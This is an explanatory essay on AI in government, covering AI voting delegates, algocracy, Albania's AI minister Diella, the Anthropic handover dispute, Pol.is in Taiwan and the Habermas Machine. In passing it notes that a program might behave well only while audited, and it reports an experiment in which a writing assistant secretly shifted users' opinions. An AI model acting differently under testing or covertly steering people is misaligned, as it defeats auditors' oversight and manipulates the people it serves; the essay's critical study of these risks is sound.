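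Models also have trouble representing minorities. In a 2025 study, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When they asked a model to answer as a member of a group, such as a blind person, it often produced what outsiders say about that group. Its answers also varied less than those of real members.

Such errors can change the result of a vote even if the delegates are very accurate overall. Suppose that 100 of a town's 1,000 voters belong to a minority. A proposal has the support of 470 of the other 900 voters but only ten of the minority, so it would fail by 520 votes to 480. The delegates predict every majority voter correctly, but they assume that minority voters think much like the majority, and wrongly count 42 of the 90 minority voters who oppose the proposal as supporters. The proposal passes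 by 522 to 478, although the delegates predicted almost 96 percent of the votes correctly.

New issues are also difficult for an AI delegate because voters' opinions can change after it is trained. In 2015 about half of Republicans told Pew that free trade agreements were good for the United States. By late 2016, after Donald Trump had campaigned against them, fewer than a third did. A delegate trained on the 2015 opinions of a Republican who then changed her mind would probably have kept voting for trade deals she now opposed.

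The models in these tests are already old, and better ones will reduce some of these errors. But no model can learn from an opinion a person hasn't formed yet. As with social media data, abolishing elections would also remove the best check on the delegates' accuracy.

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber argues in a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) that voting becomes harder to justify if AI can predict what people want. If the prediction were perfect, holding the vote would seem a waste of time. One answer is that the losers also have to accept the result. Rival parties can watch officials count paper ballots, but the loser of a predicted election would have to trust whoever runs the software.

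### Society in the loop

Under other proposals, software would make decisions and the public would supervise it. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for a person who monitors an automatic system and can correct it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that such monitoring is enough only when everybody agrees on the goal. Passengers all want the plane to land safely, but an algorithm that controls millions of driverless cars has to trade the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians.

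For such systems, Rahwan wants society as a whole in the loop. People would first have to agree on how to balance competing values, and on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Engineers would then turn that agreement into something a machine can follow, and auditors would check that it does. Rahwan accepts O'Reilly's conditions for algorithmic regulation but points out that the first, understanding the desired outcome, is itself a hard problem. For example, a city could eliminate traffic deaths by banning cars, but no one could determine from data alone whether that was worth it.

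One of his methods for learning the public's values was the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should save if it couldn't save everyone. By 2017 it had collected over 30 million decisions. The visitors chose to take part, so they were a biased sample. They tended to prefer saving the young over the old, but a German ethics commission said in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age, and in 2021 the German parliament passed a law against weighing lives by personal characteristics. Unlike the website's results, the law binds every manufacturer that wants to sell driverless cars in Germany.

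Rahwan doesn't propose to replace elections. He describes citizens as the final judges of their institutions, with "the power to replace their key actors." He agrees with the American journalist Walter Lippmann that the public can't be well informed about every policy, but he thinks it must still shape the values by which people judge experts and algorithms. He expects public feedback to work slowly, more like comments on a proposed regulation than like a thermostat. A ruling council could adopt his surveys and audits without letting citizens replace anyone, but the surveys and audits are enforceable only if citizens have that power.

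### Decisions that nobody can follow

The Irish philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy". In a 2016 paper, he argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand it well enough to object. A program that finds patterns in millions of records may give good answers for reasons that nobody can follow. As its answers improve, a government will rely on it more, and people will be less able to challenge it.

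Having an official approve every decision may not help much, because an official who can't follow the program's reasoning and knows that it is usually right has little basis for overruling it. Danaher considers several other remedies, including technology that improves people's abilities, and doubts that any would solve the problem.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to decide which claims for childcare benefit to check, and foreign nationality could raise a claimant's risk score. Staff received flagged files with no explanation of the score. The authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, often demanding tens of thousands of euros from them. The program contributed to the harm, but harsh laws and officials' own decisions caused much of it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, although Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won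 the most seats again two months later.

The reasoning of human officials can be hard to follow too. A clerk who turns down a claim out of prejudice will probably give another reason, and may believe it. Software is easier to test in one respect, because an auditor can submit 10,000 invented claims that differ only in nationality and see which ones it flags. Rahwan prefers this kind of check to reading the code, which often reveals little about how a program will behave.

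But a mother can't learn from such a test why the program flagged her claim. A program might also behave well only when someone is testing it. Rahwan compares this to the software that some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests, and concludes that auditors have to keep watching a system after it goes into use. Danaher's objection is much weaker against a simple published formula, such as the rule for drawing compact electoral districts, because anyone can check the calculation.

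### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public contracts. Diella had started as a chatbot that January. Rama promised that government tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW.

Diella's legal position was much weaker than the announcement suggested. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that President Bajram Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post. The cabinet of 16 that he approved on 15 September didn't include Diella. DW reports that the decree made Rama responsible for establishing and running the "virtual minister". If Diella awards a contract badly, parliament or the voters can still hold Rama responsible.

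Software that no one has tampered with can still produce a corrupt result if people rig the process around it. If an official writes a tender for road repairs that requires every bidder to own a machine only his cousin's company has, a program that scores the bids perfectly will choose that company.

In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors announced the findings of an investigation into the agency that built Diella, and two senior officials were put under house arrest, the Tirana Times reports. The prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The case is a reason to worry about who controls Diella's instructions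 and data, though it isn't evidence that the software is corrupt, because the tenders under suspicion didn't include Diella's own development.

The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but in August it still hadn't fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. On 17 November Rama presented a new public purchasing system. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* summed up his message as "Everything goes through 'Diella'", and 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella. A company that loses a contract needs to be able to find out why and appeal to a person who can reverse the award.

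### Human experts and AI compared

In another chapter of the handbook, Eri Bertsou and colleagues compare rule by human experts with decisions by AI. According to Pournaras and colleagues' summary of the chapter, both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder to understand and question, and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

Software has some advantages over human technocrats because it has no relatives to favour or career to protect. Officials in China hid complaints about their prefecture's leaders from the provincial government. A program that forwarded every complaint would have prevented this, but those leaders would probably have controlled the program too.

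Software also has no career to lose, so nobody can punish it, and the sanction has to fall on a person. Rahwan wants a human in the loop partly for this reason, since somebody who expects to be blamed for mistakes will try to prevent them. But as with Ms Fang at the petition office, blame helps only if it falls on somebody who can fix the problem.

Even a very capable AI system would need somebody to choose its goal. Pournaras and colleagues write that there is no established science of what a government should optimise.

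### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 this became a public argument among the heads of the biggest AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and in many cases should. They argue that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people can. Supporters give the example of driverless cars, arguing that people should let them take over once they are safer than human drivers.

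Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Rival executives opposed any general transfer of power, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

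Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He pointed to earlier essays and interviews calling for democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report.

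Amodei's distinction is useful. Nearly everyone agrees that a car shouldn't crash, and researchers can count crashes, but people disagree about what a good division of an economy's resources would be. Some jobs fall in between. An AI system that ranks patients for the last bed in intensive care is completing a task, but it is also applying a rule about whose life comes first, and somebody has to have the authority to make that rule.

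All three men say people should stay in control, so their companies' stated positions are closer than the argument suggested. Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. None of their statements binds the companies, which can change their positions, or the governments that buy their software.

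People could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years finance and politics may become too complicated for any human to understand. Danaher's problem would then apply to a whole society.

### How Pol.is finds agreement

More modestly, software can help people discuss a question and leave the decision to them. On Pol.is, an online tool that several governments have used, participants write short statements about an issue and mark other people's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to one another, so they have little to gain from picking a fight.

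The program records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, so each participant's votes form a row of numbers. It finds the two directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map, where people who voted alike end up close together. It then divides the map into groups of neighbours, without needing anyone to state their party, age or occupation.

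It then looks for statements that appeal to every group. If *A* of the *N* people in a group who voted on a statement agreed with it, the group's score is

(*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2),

and the program multiplies the groups' scores together. The extra 1 and 2 stop a few votes in a small group from producing an extreme score.

Suppose that one group has 80 members and another has 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

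| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Agree overall | Pol.is score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private drivers | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% | 0.13 |
| Require insurance | 52 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 0.41 |

A majority vote would favour the ban, but Pol.is ranks insurance higher because most people in both groups accept it. This protects the small group from a majority that ignores it. It also lets 20 people who vote against everything push every statement down the ranking. Vague statements, such as "taxis should be safe", tend to do well because few people disagree with them.

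### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Pol.is was in Taiwan. After students occupied parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China, volunteers from a civic technology group worked with a government minister to set up vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online. In 2015 participants used it to discuss Uber, which was letting drivers without taxi licences carry passengers.

Taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and other interested people spent several weeks voting on one another's statements. At most a few thousand people took part, all by choice, in a country of about 23 million. They soon formed two main camps, one that wanted to restrict Uber and one that liked it. The organisers had promised to put widely supported statements on the agenda of a public meeting, so participants had a reason to write statements that the other camp could accept. About 95 percent agreed that the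 government should use the occasion to make taxi companies improve their service. Requiring insurance and registration also had wide support.

Officials then met Uber, the taxi companies and academics in a discussion that anyone could watch online. In 2016 the government introduced rules for a new type of taxi that could take bookings through an app and didn't have to be painted yellow. The apps had to show passengers who the driver was and what the trip would cost, and they couldn't undercut ordinary taxi fares. Much of this came from the statements the two camps had agreed on.

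The agreement didn't settle the dispute with Uber, which kept using unlicensed drivers. Taiwan's parliament raised the maximum fine to 25 million Taiwan dollars (about 800,000 US dollars), and in February 2017 Uber suspended its service. It returned two months later with cars from licensed rental companies. In 2019 the transport ministry restricted that arrangement, and many of Uber's drivers moved into the new taxi category.

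So the consultation helped write the rules, but Uber obeyed them only because of the law. The government didn't have to adopt anything the participants agreed on. In 2018 the journalist Chris Horton reported in *MIT Technology Review* that vTaiwan had handled 26 issues and that about 80 percent had led to government action. That rate is high, but a government can raise it by choosing issues on which it already wants to act. Officials used vTaiwan less in later years. In the same essay series as Barry and Gubbels, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam examine consultations under the Obama administration and in Singapore, and warn that online platforms can attract many participants without giving them real influence.

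### The Habermas Machine and later tools

Pol.is can rank statements but can't write better ones. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker, published an experiment with an AI mediator that could write better statements. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the winning draft. Members wrote criticisms of it, and the system produced a revised version.

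Participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms and didn't just repeat the majority's view.

The human mediators were other participants earning a bonus, not professionals, so a good professional might have done better than the machine. Participants also sent their reasons to a program and never talked to each other, whereas Habermas held that people reach a legitimate agreement by giving one another reasons. Nobody checked the facts in what participants wrote. The groups' statements also had no practical consequences, so compromise was easier than it would be for people about to lose money or rights.

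Whoever runs such a mediator could also use it to steer people. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side of a debate about social media. The assistant changed what they wrote, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards its side.

Later projects have focused on scale. Face-to-face panels usually have tens or hundreds of members, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools that summarise opinions could let far more people take part. In early 2025, the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Pol.is and Google's AI models to collect ideas for its next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents, or about a tenth of the city's population, cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of the people who voted on them. The results were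 advisory, and local officials could still decide which ideas to fund.

Landemore goes further in a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. AI companies each already reach about a billion people, so she proposes using their best models to ask the public questions about AI. No government has ever been able to hold a conversation on that scale. But the companies would then be surveying the public on how governments should regulate them, so someone independent would have to write the questions and check the answers.

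### A citizens' assembly on AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang propose an assembly of ordinary people to influence how fast AI develops. They start from the fact that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all just agreed that the pace should slow, but none of them could safely slow down alone. The United States and China face the same difficulty with each other.

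They compare this to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only if he doubts the others will stay. Suppose two companies get 4 points each if both slow down. A company that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets nothing. Slowing down is worth it if a company thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to do the same, because 4 × 0.75 = 3.

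The companies lack confidence in each other. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators examine their systems, but Landemore and Tang argue that a company's rivals won't trust evaluators it has hired to judge it by its own standards. They want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments, so that all sides can trust it.

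The argument depends on the payoffs. If a company that raced while its rival slowed down got 5 points instead of 3, it would do better by racing no matter what its rival did, and reassurance wouldn't help. Some people in Washington and Beijing probably do see a lead in AI as worth that much. The assembly might also struggle to be independent. If it had 1,000 members picked at random from the world's population, about 170 would live in China, where people hide their opinions of the party even in anonymous surveys.

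Such an assembly would have no legal power over any company or country, and previous assemblies have varied widely in influence. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly chosen French citizens for ways to cut carbon emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then dropped or weakened many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

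Ireland's assembly had more effect. In 2017, 64 percent of its members who voted on the question supported allowing abortion for any reason. Parliament wasn't obliged to agree, but it called a referendum on removing the constitutional ban. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters approved the removal.

An assembly might also set limits in advance on what officials may do in a crisis. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests this for AI emergencies, when officials may have no time to consult anyone, and adds that an assembly could later review whether they acted legitimately. If it found that they hadn't, a parliament or court would still have to act on its findings.
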